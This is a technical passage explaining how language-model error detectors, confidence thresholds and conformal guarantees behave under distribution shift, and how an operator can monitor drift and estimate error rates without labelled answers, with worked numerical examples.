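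Chauhan and colleagues tested transfer by training ensembles on one dataset and evaluating them on a related one. They paired two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions, two subsets of a programming benchmark, and long answers about rivers with long answers about mushrooms. The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of an ensemble trained on data from the same source as the test dataset.

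These shifts are mild because they only go from one set of mathematics problems to another. Chauhan and colleagues say that transfer between language models or between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, remains untested and could cause much larger losses.

An ensemble has few inputs, so it needs few labels. A weighted average of the scores often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and logistic regression after 200 to 300. A company could label that many clinic answers and refit the weights, which would be safer than assuming the trivia weights still apply.

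Chauhan and colleagues also report that ensembles of sampling scores alone were nearly as effective as full ensembles, which add token probabilities and self-assessment. The sampling ensembles beat the best single sampling score in 19 of 20 short-answer cases, but their average AUROC was about 0.79, no better than the best single score of any type. The added scores helped considerably in some cases. On one set of mathematics problems, the sampling ensemble for Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.785 and the full ensemble 0.902.

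A strong combined result doesn't show that every input contributed, as *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues about hidden states. To test whether the probe contributes, researchers can fit the ensemble with and without it and compare the two versions on new data. Phillips and colleagues' table allows this comparison for a single sampling score, and the probe's contribution was inconsistent.

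### Adding a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues use a second language model, which they call a verifier, to catch more self-consistent errors. Models share few of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. One probe scores the first model's hidden state, a second probe scores the verifier's, and the final score is a weighted average:

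score = (1 − λ) · s_model + λ · s_verifier.

Tan and colleagues choose λ on validation data, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If the first probe scores an answer 0.2, the second scores it 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the final score is 0.5.

For most models, the verifier was Qwen2.5 14B. On self-consistent errors, it raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set. The gain was larger, from 0.75 to 0.83, under a mild shift in which the probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on science questions, or vice versa.

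The gain from adding a verifier depends heavily on the verifier's size. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the AUROC to between 0.836 and 0.845. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, but the larger model's probe alone reached 0.874, so the original probe contributed almost nothing. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, which gives the original probe no weight. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses only the hidden states of a separate observer model.

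A company that can afford to run a 70-billion-parameter verifier might prefer to use that model to answer the questions. The method also can't detect a misconception that both models learned.

### Following a probe's score through a conversation

SpikeScore, which Deng and colleagues introduced in their comparison of six question sets, applies an ordinary probe to a series of replies. After the model's first answer, a program sends increasingly demanding follow-up messages, such as a request to continue or to reflect on what the model has written. SAPLMA, the multilayer accuracy probe, scores every reply. Deng and colleagues expected more reversals in conversations that start from a wrong answer, because the model would correct itself and then return to its mistake.

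If S₁, …, S_K are the probe's scores for the K answers, SpikeScore is the largest second difference:

max |S_{k+1} − 2S_k + S_{k−1}|, for k from 2 to K − 1.

(The paper starts k at 1, which would require a score from before the first answer.) Scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.35 have absolute second differences of 0.4, 1.1 and 0.65, so SpikeScore is 1.1. If every score is 0.9, SpikeScore is 0, even though the probe's scores indicate that every answer is likely to be wrong.

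A probe that transfers badly can still be useful because SpikeScore removes any constant effect of the topic and keeps only sudden changes. For example, if the topic of drugs adds 0.2 to every score in a conversation, each second difference changes by 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0. However, SpikeScore would probably miss a wrong answer that the model maintains steadily through every turn.

With training on one question set and testing on the other five, SpikeScore's average AUROC was 0.747 for both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, 0.786 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.787 for Qwen3 14B. SAPLMA's score for the first answer alone reached 0.57 to 0.58. The improvement doesn't depend entirely on hidden states. Replacing SAPLMA with perplexity, which needs no training, gave SpikeScore averages of 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for perplexity on the first answer.

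Deng and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones:

P(wrong scores higher) ≥ (δ − 1)² / ((r² + 1)c² + (δ − 1)²).

Here δ is the mean SpikeScore for wrong answers divided by the mean for right answers, r is the same ratio for the standard deviations, and c is the standard deviation for right answers divided by their mean. With δ = 2, r = 2.5 and c = 0.2, the bound is 1/1.29, or 0.775. But these values were measured on the same six question sets, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for a clinic's questions, where δ could be lower.

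Performance levels off after 15 to 20 turns and then declines slightly, because even conversations that start from a right answer eventually drift. Deng and colleagues use 20 answers, so each question requires 19 extra generations, nearly twice as many as semantic entropy usually needs. The system can't generate them in parallel, since each reply depends on the previous ones. At the 4.3 seconds per answer that Salehmohamed and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B, the check would take about 80 seconds. That might be acceptable for reviewing stored answers, but not while a user waits.

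### Sampling only some of the answers

A two-stage design reduces the cost by running a cheap detector first and an expensive one only where needed. Liu gives the general formula. If detector i costs cᵢ and passes on a share βᵢ of the answers it receives, the average cost per question is

c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …

Running a probe takes negligible compute. If a system draws ten more samples only for the 15% of answers the probe flags, it averages 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 extra generations per question, instead of the 10 needed to resample every answer.

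Savings in practice have been smaller. In Liu's cascade of low-compute detectors, the first stage passed 42.6% of questions to the next stage, and the cascade used about 72% of the computation needed to run every detector on every question. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) compares a model's samples first and uses a second model only for some questions. This saved up to 28% of the computation while keeping 95% of the largest improvement in detection. The first stage already requires sampling, which limits the possible savings.

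The first stage limits how many errors the system can catch. Suppose the company's assistant answers 1,000 trivia questions and gets 100 wrong. The probe passes the 150 answers with the highest error scores to the second stage, and 60 of them are wrong. If semantic entropy flags 80% of those 60, the system catches 48 errors. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 60, because the other 40 never reach it.

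Now suppose that the clinic's visitors ask 1,000 questions, the model gets 300 wrong, and the probe performs no better than chance. If the probe still sends 15% of answers to the second stage, only about 45 of the wrong ones get there, and the second stage flags 36 of them. Sampling every answer would have flagged 240. The system still averages 1.5 extra generations per question, so the company couldn't detect the problem from its computing bill.

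If the second stage lets semantic entropy overrule the probe, self-consistent errors that the probe correctly flagged will pass, because all ten samples agree. Basing the final decision on both scores keeps the probe's evidence. The company could also send a random 2% of the answers that the probe accepts to the second stage, which would add 0.85 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.17 generations per question. A rise in disagreement among the samples for those questions would suggest that the probe is missing more errors, although this check would not detect errors that the model repeats across samples.

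## What shift does to thresholds and error guarantees

A detector can rank answers as well as before a shift and still let too many errors through, because an operator uses a threshold, not the ranking itself, to decide which answers pass. Suppose the company's detector catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 trivia answers, 200 are wrong. The detector flags 160 of these and 80 of the correct answers, so 40 of the 760 answers that pass are wrong, a residual risk of 5.3%. At the clinic, half of the answers are wrong. The detector's AUROC and the shares of wrong and correct answers it flags haven't changed, so out of 1,000 answers it flags 400 of the 500 wrong ones and 50 of the 500 correct ones. Of the 550 that pass, 100 are wrong, which raises the residual risk to 18%.

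A fall in the error rate instead raises the share of flags that are false alarms. If only 25 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 20 of them along with about 98 correct answers, so only 17% of its flags mark real errors. A pharmacist who sees mostly false alarms might stop reading the flags closely.

The table gives results for the same detector at four error rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are errors) and recall (the share of errors flagged).

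| Share of answers that are wrong | Questions answered | Error rate among those | Flags that are right | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 0.6% | 17% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 76% | 5.3% | 67% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 55% | 18% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 93% | 25% | 75% | 99% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

For an answer that passes, the odds of being wrong are the original odds multiplied by

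(1 − true positive rate)/(1 − false positive rate),

which is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. Odds of 1 to 4 on trivia become 1 to 18, while even odds at the clinic become 1 to 4.5.

Lowering the threshold can bring the clinic's residual risk back to 5.3%, but the company would have to withhold many more correct answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector's AUROC is 0.93, and the share of correct answers withheld would rise from 10% to 38%. The assistant would then answer only 33% of the clinic's questions.

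### Moving a threshold between domains

In HalluScan, Cherif chose thresholds that maximized F1 on one set of questions and applied them to the others. The four models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their answers were wrong 93% of the time on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Averaged over six detectors, thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA had an F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA, 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge had an F1 of 0.39, 0.41 and 0.19 on the same three sets.

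Flagging every answer would have produced a drop similar to the one from 0.85 to 0.06, with scores of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05. The thresholds from TruthfulQA therefore did about as well as no detector on ARC-Challenge and slightly worse on the other two sets. Cherif attributes the pattern mainly to the different error rates. A full search on TruthfulQA should have found an F1 of about 0.96, because a low enough threshold flags every answer. The search may have left out thresholds that low. The ARC-Challenge figures are very uncertain because they depend on five wrong answers, all from one model.

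F1 can therefore mislead comparisons of detectors across question sets. In the table above, the detector's F1 is highest where its residual risk is worst, and flagging every answer gives an even higher F1 there. Comparing detectors on the same answers avoids part of this problem. Reporting the true and false positive rates at the chosen threshold is more useful, because an operator can use them to calculate the table's other columns for any expected error rate.

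Cherif's results also show that a single threshold can be safe in one domain and unsafe in another. Cherif sorted all 600 answers by a detector score based on agreement among five samples, then divided them into eight equal groups. Even in the group with the most agreement, 27 of the 75 answers (36%) were wrong. At most five of these errors can have come from ARC-Challenge, so at least 22 came from the two harder sets. A user could safely trust an answer with that much agreement on an ARC-Challenge question, but not on a TruthfulQA question.

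### Split conformal calibration

Some methods for choosing a threshold come with a guarantee about the resulting error rate. Many of them use conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe the split version for numerical predictions. Adapted to a detector, it has five steps:

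1. Collect n correct answers that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score each of them.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of correct answers to flag by mistake.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The score there is the threshold.
5. Flag any new answer that scores above it.

With 99 correct answers and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new correct answer comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The detector flags the answer only if its score is among the ten highest, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

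The guarantee holds for any score distribution and any detector, however poor. Random scores would have the same guarantee, although they would catch only about 10% of errors. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 99 answers may give a rate somewhat above 10%.

Exchangeability makes every position in the ranking equally likely, and a new domain breaks exchangeability. If 30% of the clinic's correct answers score above the trivia threshold, perhaps because many of its questions have several right answers, the false-alarm rate there is 30%. Collecting more trivia answers would make the estimate of the trivia threshold more precise, but it wouldn't correct the false-alarm rate at the clinic.

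Most tests of this problem in language models use prediction sets instead of flags. For each multiple-choice question, the method keeps every option whose score is below a threshold, aiming for 90% of these sets to contain the right option. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open-weight models on one subject from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and tested them on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

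The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied eight models of up to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions. They compressed the models to 4 bits per weight and used a temperature of 0.5. With thresholds calibrated under these settings, 90.2% of the prediction sets contained the right option. With thresholds from eleven other combinations of compression and temperature, an average of 63.9% did. The effect differed between models and question sets, and some mismatches made the prediction sets larger than necessary.

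The Bank of Canada example shows how temperature can cause this. Suppose "cut" is the right answer and has a probability of 0.3 at T = 1. If an option's score is 1 minus its probability, "cut" scores 0.7, and the method keeps it because the threshold is 0.75. At T = 0.5 the three options stay in the same order, but the probability of "cut" falls to 0.20 and its score rises to 0.80, so the method drops it.

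Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't test sampling-based methods or probes, but the two should respond differently to temperature. Changing the temperature directly changes semantic entropy but doesn't affect a probe on the question's last token, because the model applies temperature only when choosing its next token. Compression can change the hidden states, so an operator who compresses a model should recalibrate both kinds of detector.

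### False alarms and residual risk

The procedure above limits the share of correct answers that the detector flags, but not the share of wrong answers among those that pass. The detector in the table has a false-alarm rate of 10% in every row, while its residual risk ranges from 0.6% to 75%.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, control false alarms while combining several sampling-based scores. They calibrate only on questions that the model usually answers correctly. For each score, they compute a conformal p-value:

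(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one)/(1 + n).

If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new answer's score, the p-value is 0.05. With a single score and a target of 10%, the detector could flag any answer with a p-value of 0.1 or less. Combining scores requires stricter limits, because each extra score is another chance of a false alarm. With five scores, the rule flags an answer if its lowest p-value is below about 0.009, if its two lowest are below about 0.018, and so on up to all five below 0.044. A safety margin makes these limits slightly stricter. With 99 calibration questions, no p-value can be lower than 0.01, so one extreme score cannot trigger a flag on its own.

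A false-alarm guarantee survives a pure prevalence shift, where only the mix of right and wrong answers changes, because correct answers keep the same scores. A guarantee about residual risk doesn't survive this shift, because it depends on that mix. The false-alarm guarantee fails if correct answers score higher in the new domain than in the old one. In that case, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's claim that a less diverse calibration set mainly reduces the share of errors caught and leaves the false-alarm guarantee valid can't hold.

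To control residual risk, an operator has to calibrate on right and wrong answers together. Phillips and colleagues choose the highest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set, without allowing for chance variation in that set. If the true error rate among accepted answers were 10%, a sample of 100 accepted answers would still contain five or fewer errors about 6% of the time. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, claim a bound on this error rate that allows for the size of the calibration set. Their bound also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

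### Reweighting the calibration set

One repair gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new questions. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each example by

w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among old inputs.

Suppose 80 of the company's 100 correct calibration answers are about films and 20 are about health, and these proportions are reversed at the clinic. Each film answer gets a weight of 20/80, or 0.25, and each health answer a weight of 80/20, or 4. If 4 film answers and 6 health answers score above 1, a threshold of 1 flags 10% of the calibration answers. After weighting, those ten answers count for 4 × 0.25 + 6 × 4 = 25 out of 100, so the same threshold would flag about 25% of correct answers at the clinic.

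To get back to 10%, the company has to raise the threshold. The method also adds the new answer's weight to the total and treats its score as infinite, to allow for uncertainty about where it will fall. For a health question, the total weight becomes 104, of which at most 10.4 can lie above the threshold. The new answer accounts for 4, and the remaining 6.4 leaves room for only one of the 20 health answers.

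Reweighting also makes the calibration set less informative. The effective sample size, commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw², is 31 here. The company has 100 labelled answers, but its threshold is about as uncertain as one based on 31 answers from the clinic.

The company can estimate the weights without labels from the clinic by training a classifier to tell the old questions from the clinic's. If the two sets are equal in size and the classifier gives a question an 80% chance of coming from the clinic, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aircraft wing noise with five input variables, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals did so 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using estimated weights raised the second figure to 91.0%.

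Questions in natural language are much harder to compare than five numbers. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the method needs covariate shift to hold and the density ratio to be known or well approximated. Lin and colleagues therefore convert each question into 384 numbers with a small sentence-embedding model and train the classifier on those. They also replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives every question in the batch the same threshold. In their MMLU experiments, the median share of sets containing the right option rose for all 16 models and severe shortfalls became rarer, but the sets became somewhat larger. Their guarantee still has a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two domains, and an operator can't measure that gap without labels from the new domain.

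If the calibration set has no health questions, reweighting the film questions can't make them represent health questions. When the new question's weight dominates the total, the threshold becomes infinite. A prediction set then includes every option, which is uninformative but harmless. But a detector calibrated to limit false alarms would flag nothing and miss every error. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in medical guidelines, because it assumes that the correct answer to a question stays the same.

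### Updating the threshold from feedback

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method after each prediction instead of modelling the shift. Their rule is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used to set the threshold at step t, and γ is the step size. The value of err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine successes.

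The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data, without exchangeability. After T steps, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 labelled outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 would reduce it to 1.9 points after 1,000 outcomes, but α_t would fluctuate more, so the sets would alternate between too large and too small. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes a successor method that adapts to the size of the shift.

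Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on data such as stock-market volatility, where the true outcome always becomes known. An assistant's operator rarely learns whether an answer was right, and may never check the withheld answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) adapts the idea to a model that answers or abstains, and counts each withheld answer as zero loss. The rule therefore controls errors as a share of all questions, which can be much lower than residual risk. In the clinic example, wrong answers that pass make up 10% of all questions but 18% of the questions answered.

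*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) bounds residual risk itself, using only partial feedback such as a thumbs up or down on the answers shown. Over T questions, the total excess over the target grows at most in proportion to √T, so the bound on the average excess per question shrinks as 1/√T and is a tenth as large with 100 times as many questions. The feedback must reflect whether the answer was right, because a patient who gives a thumbs up to a fluent but wrong dosage would push the threshold in the wrong direction.

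Another approach adds newly checked outputs to the calibration set. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) does this for language models and aims to limit the expected share of unacceptable outputs among those selected. That target is close to residual risk, but someone still has to judge the outputs.

### Which thresholds can be repaired

Semantic entropy gives an operator few thresholds to choose from. Ten samples can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the counting version can take at most 42 values, and many answers score zero. The strictest threshold that still lets the assistant answer accepts all of these zero-scoring answers, so their error rate is a minimum for the residual risk, which Phillips and colleagues call a risk floor.

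Prevalence shift can raise the lowest residual risk that any threshold can achieve. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones have zero entropy, and that the strictest threshold accepts only these. If 200 of 1,000 trivia answers are wrong, it accepts 20 wrong answers and 480 right ones, so the residual risk is 4%. If 500 of 1,000 answers at the clinic are wrong, it accepts 50 wrong answers and 300 right ones, and the risk rises to 14%. A target of 5% is therefore achievable on trivia, but no threshold can meet it at the clinic.

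Karimi and colleagues try to catch low-entropy errors by raising the uncertainty score when the main group of answers looks unstable. In their example, nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The adjustment raises the score from 0.55 to 0.62, above the threshold of 0.58, so the system abstains. The adjustment works by multiplying the odds u/(1 − u), where u is the original score. But if all the samples form one group, u is 0 and no multiplier changes it, so the system would still accept Sydney if all ten samples named it.

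A probe's scores are spread over a continuous range, so an operator can usually make the threshold stricter. But the scores depend on how common errors were in the probe's training data. Suppose a well-calibrated probe was trained on data with 20% wrong answers and gives a new answer a 20% risk of being wrong. If half of the answers are now wrong, but right and wrong answers each look the same as they did in training, the prior odds of an error have risen from 0.25 to 1. The new answer's odds of being wrong rise by the same factor of four, so its actual risk is 50%. The operator can apply this correction to every score after estimating the new error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits the conformal version of the correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

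The correction fails if the clinic's topics have also moved the probe's scores. A new threshold can fix this if every score has moved by the same amount. But if the probe now ranks answers no better than chance, as some probes did on unfamiliar questions, every threshold gives the same residual risk, the model's overall error rate. If half of the answers are wrong, a feedback rule with a 5% target for residual risk would keep tightening the threshold until the assistant answered almost nothing.

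## Detecting a change in inputs without labelled answers

The company has to notice that something has changed before it can repair a threshold. Checking the clinic's answers takes an expert's time, but software can run a drift test, which compares each week's questions, answers and detector scores with those in the calibration set. The test can detect new kinds of question or a change in the scores, but not which answers are wrong.

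### What an operator can watch

| Signal | A worrying cause of change | A harmless cause of change |
|---|---|---|
| Question embeddings | New topics | New wording of the same questions |
| Hidden states | New topics, or an unannounced new model | A new greeting in the prompt |
| Detector scores | More wrong answers | A new answer format |
| Semantic entropy | More guessing by the model | More questions with several right answers |
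| Answer length | A change the provider made to the model | Users asking for more detail |
| Refusals | Questions the model can't answer | More requests the assistant should decline |
| Language and topic | A new group of users | A holiday or a news story |

The system already has most of this information, or can obtain it with little extra computation. Semantic entropy needs extra samples, but the company can draw them for a small random subset of questions. The subset has to be random, because if the company sampled only the answers its probe flags, a change in the probe's scores could look like a change in entropy.

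Answer length can reveal a change the operator didn't make. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how GPT-4 began to follow instructions and write code differently in March 2023, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on developer forums exposed the change after about a week, and no monitoring alert went off. The paper suggests tracking the distribution of output lengths and the similarity of new outputs to earlier ones.

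The easiest way to track refusals is to run the old and new versions of a system on the same stored questions. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of questions that switch from an answer to a refusal or the reverse, so 30 switches in 1,000 questions give a drift of 3%. *RADE* warns that this statistic misses any change in content. If the new version recommends a different dose, for example, the change isn't counted because both versions answered.

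*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that monitors an assistant without anyone reading users' messages. The system gives each exchange 21 labels, such as topic, intent, formality, language and length. A language model assigns the labels that require understanding the text. Software then compares the labels' daily totals with those for the questions Microsoft uses in offline testing.

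For each label, the system computes a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common. To get an alignment score, it divides this distance by the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories, then subtracts the result from 1. A perfect match scores 1, while a distance of 0.2 and a shuffled average of 0.5 give a score of 0.6. The score measures the size of a mismatch, not its statistical significance. Labels can also be too coarse to capture differences that affect errors. A question about a common antibiotic and one about a rare metabolic disorder could share all 21 labels, even though the model is more likely to get the second one wrong.

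### Testing whether a group of questions has changed

Embeddings keep more detail than labels. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups of embeddings by measuring whether questions resemble others in their own group more than they resemble questions in the other group. In the version that Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested in *Failing Loudly*, the similarity of two embeddings a and b is

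k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them and σ is the median distance between points in the two groups combined. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity near 0. With m reference questions x and n new questions x′,

MMD² = Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)/(mn).

The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same source, the terms roughly cancel.

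Suppose each embedding is a single number, the reference questions lie at 0 and 1, and the new ones at 3 and 4. The median distance is 2.5. The similarity within each group is 0.67, the average similarity between groups is 0.065, and MMD² is 0.67 + 0.67 − 0.13 = 1.21.

A permutation test shows whether a value this high could easily arise by chance:

1. Pool the two groups, shuffle them and split them into new groups of the original sizes.
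2. Compute MMD² for the shuffled groups.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Divide 1 plus the number of shuffled values at least as high as the real one by 1,000. This is the p-value.

At a 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm if at most 49 shuffled values are as high as the real one. The example has too few questions to trigger an alarm. Four numbers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value can't fall below about a third, even though the real split has the highest MMD² (the others give −0.72 and −0.49).

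A simpler option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a single number, such as the detector score. If 64% of the calibration answers and 43% of this week's answers have a detector score below 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 0.21. An operator who runs the test on several numbers can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

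Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on image classifiers, using handwritten digits and small photographs. Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, and running them on the classifier's output probabilities was the best approach overall. It detected large shifts 54% of the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts at the same rate. The closest equivalent for the company would be a test on its detector's scores, though the experiments didn't cover generated text.

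### Measuring how unusual one question is

Rabanser and colleagues point out that their tests can't determine whether any particular input is unusual. The Mahalanobis distance can help with that, because it compares one hidden state h with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reference hidden states:

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The covariance matters because some combinations of values are common and others rare. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.4 for the first and 40 for the second, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together. The company could flag any question whose distance exceeds that of 99% of held-out trivia questions.

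Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this distance on two older kinds of model, one that summarizes BBC articles and one that translates English into French. They computed it from the encoder's final-layer hidden states, averaged over all input tokens. AUROC is the probability that a text from a new source has a larger distance than a text from the familiar source. For the summarizer, the AUROC was 0.97 on Reddit stories but only 0.65 on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

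Subtracting each text's distance to a large sample of general web text raised these figures to 0.998 and 0.83. This relative distance shows whether a text is closer to the reference data than to general web text. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the output tokens, scored 0.91 on Reddit but 0.42 on the news articles, so it ranked news from other publishers as slightly more familiar than the BBC's.

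A large distance doesn't mean that an output is bad. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate the summaries and computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between ratings and scores. Across all sources, the relative distance of the output had a correlation of 0.39 with quality, and combining it with perplexity gave 0.42. Among BBC summaries alone, the correlation was 0.05 for relative distance and 0.26 for perplexity. So the distance can identify sources on which the model does badly, but it barely helps find the bad summaries within a familiar source.

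The distance can also rank unfamiliar inputs as more normal than familiar ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested five models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters, using nine summary measures of how hidden states change between layers. With Qwen3 0.6B and non-hateful messages as the reference, the distance detected hateful messages with an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful messages were closer to the reference than other non-hateful messages more often than not. A linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.644 on the same measures, so they did contain information that helps separate the two kinds of message.

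The reason is that the average distance of a group depends on its spread as well as its centre:

average MD = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C),

where ν and C are the new group's mean and covariance, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single number, a reference mean of 0 and a reference variance of 1, the reference questions have an average distance of 1. If the new questions have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, their average distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An alarm for large distances would miss this change. MMD can detect it, given enough questions, because the two distributions differ.

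Text length can make a distance score look better than it is. One score in Saghir's experiments separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when the two groups had similar lengths. An operator who wants to detect new topics should therefore compare questions of similar length.

MMD is suited to finding a changed population, and the Mahalanobis distance to finding a single unusual input. If geography rises from 10% to 60% of a week's trivia questions, the mix is unusual even though no individual question is. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) gives the same reason for testing windows of traffic to detect people trying to copy a model by sending many individually plausible queries. One question about a rare drug among 1,000 trivia questions barely changes MMD, but its Mahalanobis distance may be large. Group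 tests in general have difficulty detecting shifts that affect only a small share of inputs. With 1,000 images, Rabanser and colleagues' best approach detected a shift 84% of the time when it affected every image and 54% when it affected a tenth of them.

### Estimating the error rate from unlabelled scores

A drift test detects a difference, but an operator mainly wants to know how many answers are now wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC) to estimate this. ATC first sets a threshold t so that the share of calibration answers scoring above t equals the share that are wrong. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new answers that score above t.

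In the trivia data, 36 of 100 answers are wrong, so t is set so that 36 answers score above it. Suppose these are 25 of the wrong answers and 11 of the 64 right ones. The estimate is correct on trivia because the number of wrong answers it misses equals the number of right answers it counts as wrong. At the clinic, 78 of 100 answers are wrong. If the scores within each group, wrong and right, are distributed as they were on trivia, about 54 wrong answers and 4 right ones exceed t. ATC then estimates an error rate of 58%, which is 20 points too low.

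If only the share of wrong answers has changed, a method known as adjusted count recovers the right figure:

(share above t − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.580 − 0.172)/(0.694 − 0.172) = 0.78.

But this correction depends on medical errors scoring as high as trivia errors. If only half of the medical errors exceed t, the corrected estimate is 49%.

Every label-free estimate depends on some assumption of this kind.

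| Method | Estimated error rate | Assumption about the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1 minus the average confidence | Confidence equals the chance of being right |
| Difference of confidence | Old error rate plus the fall in average confidence | Accuracy falls by as much as confidence |
| Reweighting | Error rate on old examples, weighted to resemble the new ones | Similar inputs carry the same risk as before, and the old data include them |
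| Disagreement | Share of inputs on which two separately trained models differ | The models disagree as often as one of them is wrong |
| ATC | Share of answers scoring above t | Missed errors and false alarms still balance |
| Adjusted count | Share above t, corrected as shown | The true and false positive rates stay the same |

(The formula for difference of confidence in Garg and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign, so a fall in confidence would lower the estimated error rate.)

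Garg and colleagues compared all of these except adjusted count on image and text classifiers. ATC was usually the most accurate. On Amazon reviews classified by DistilBERT, a small language model, its estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On image collections with kinds of object absent from the training data, its better version was off by an average of 7 to 18 points. The clinic's questions are more like the second case. None of the models generated text, so these figures are only a rough guide to how accurate ATC's estimates would be for an assistant's answers.

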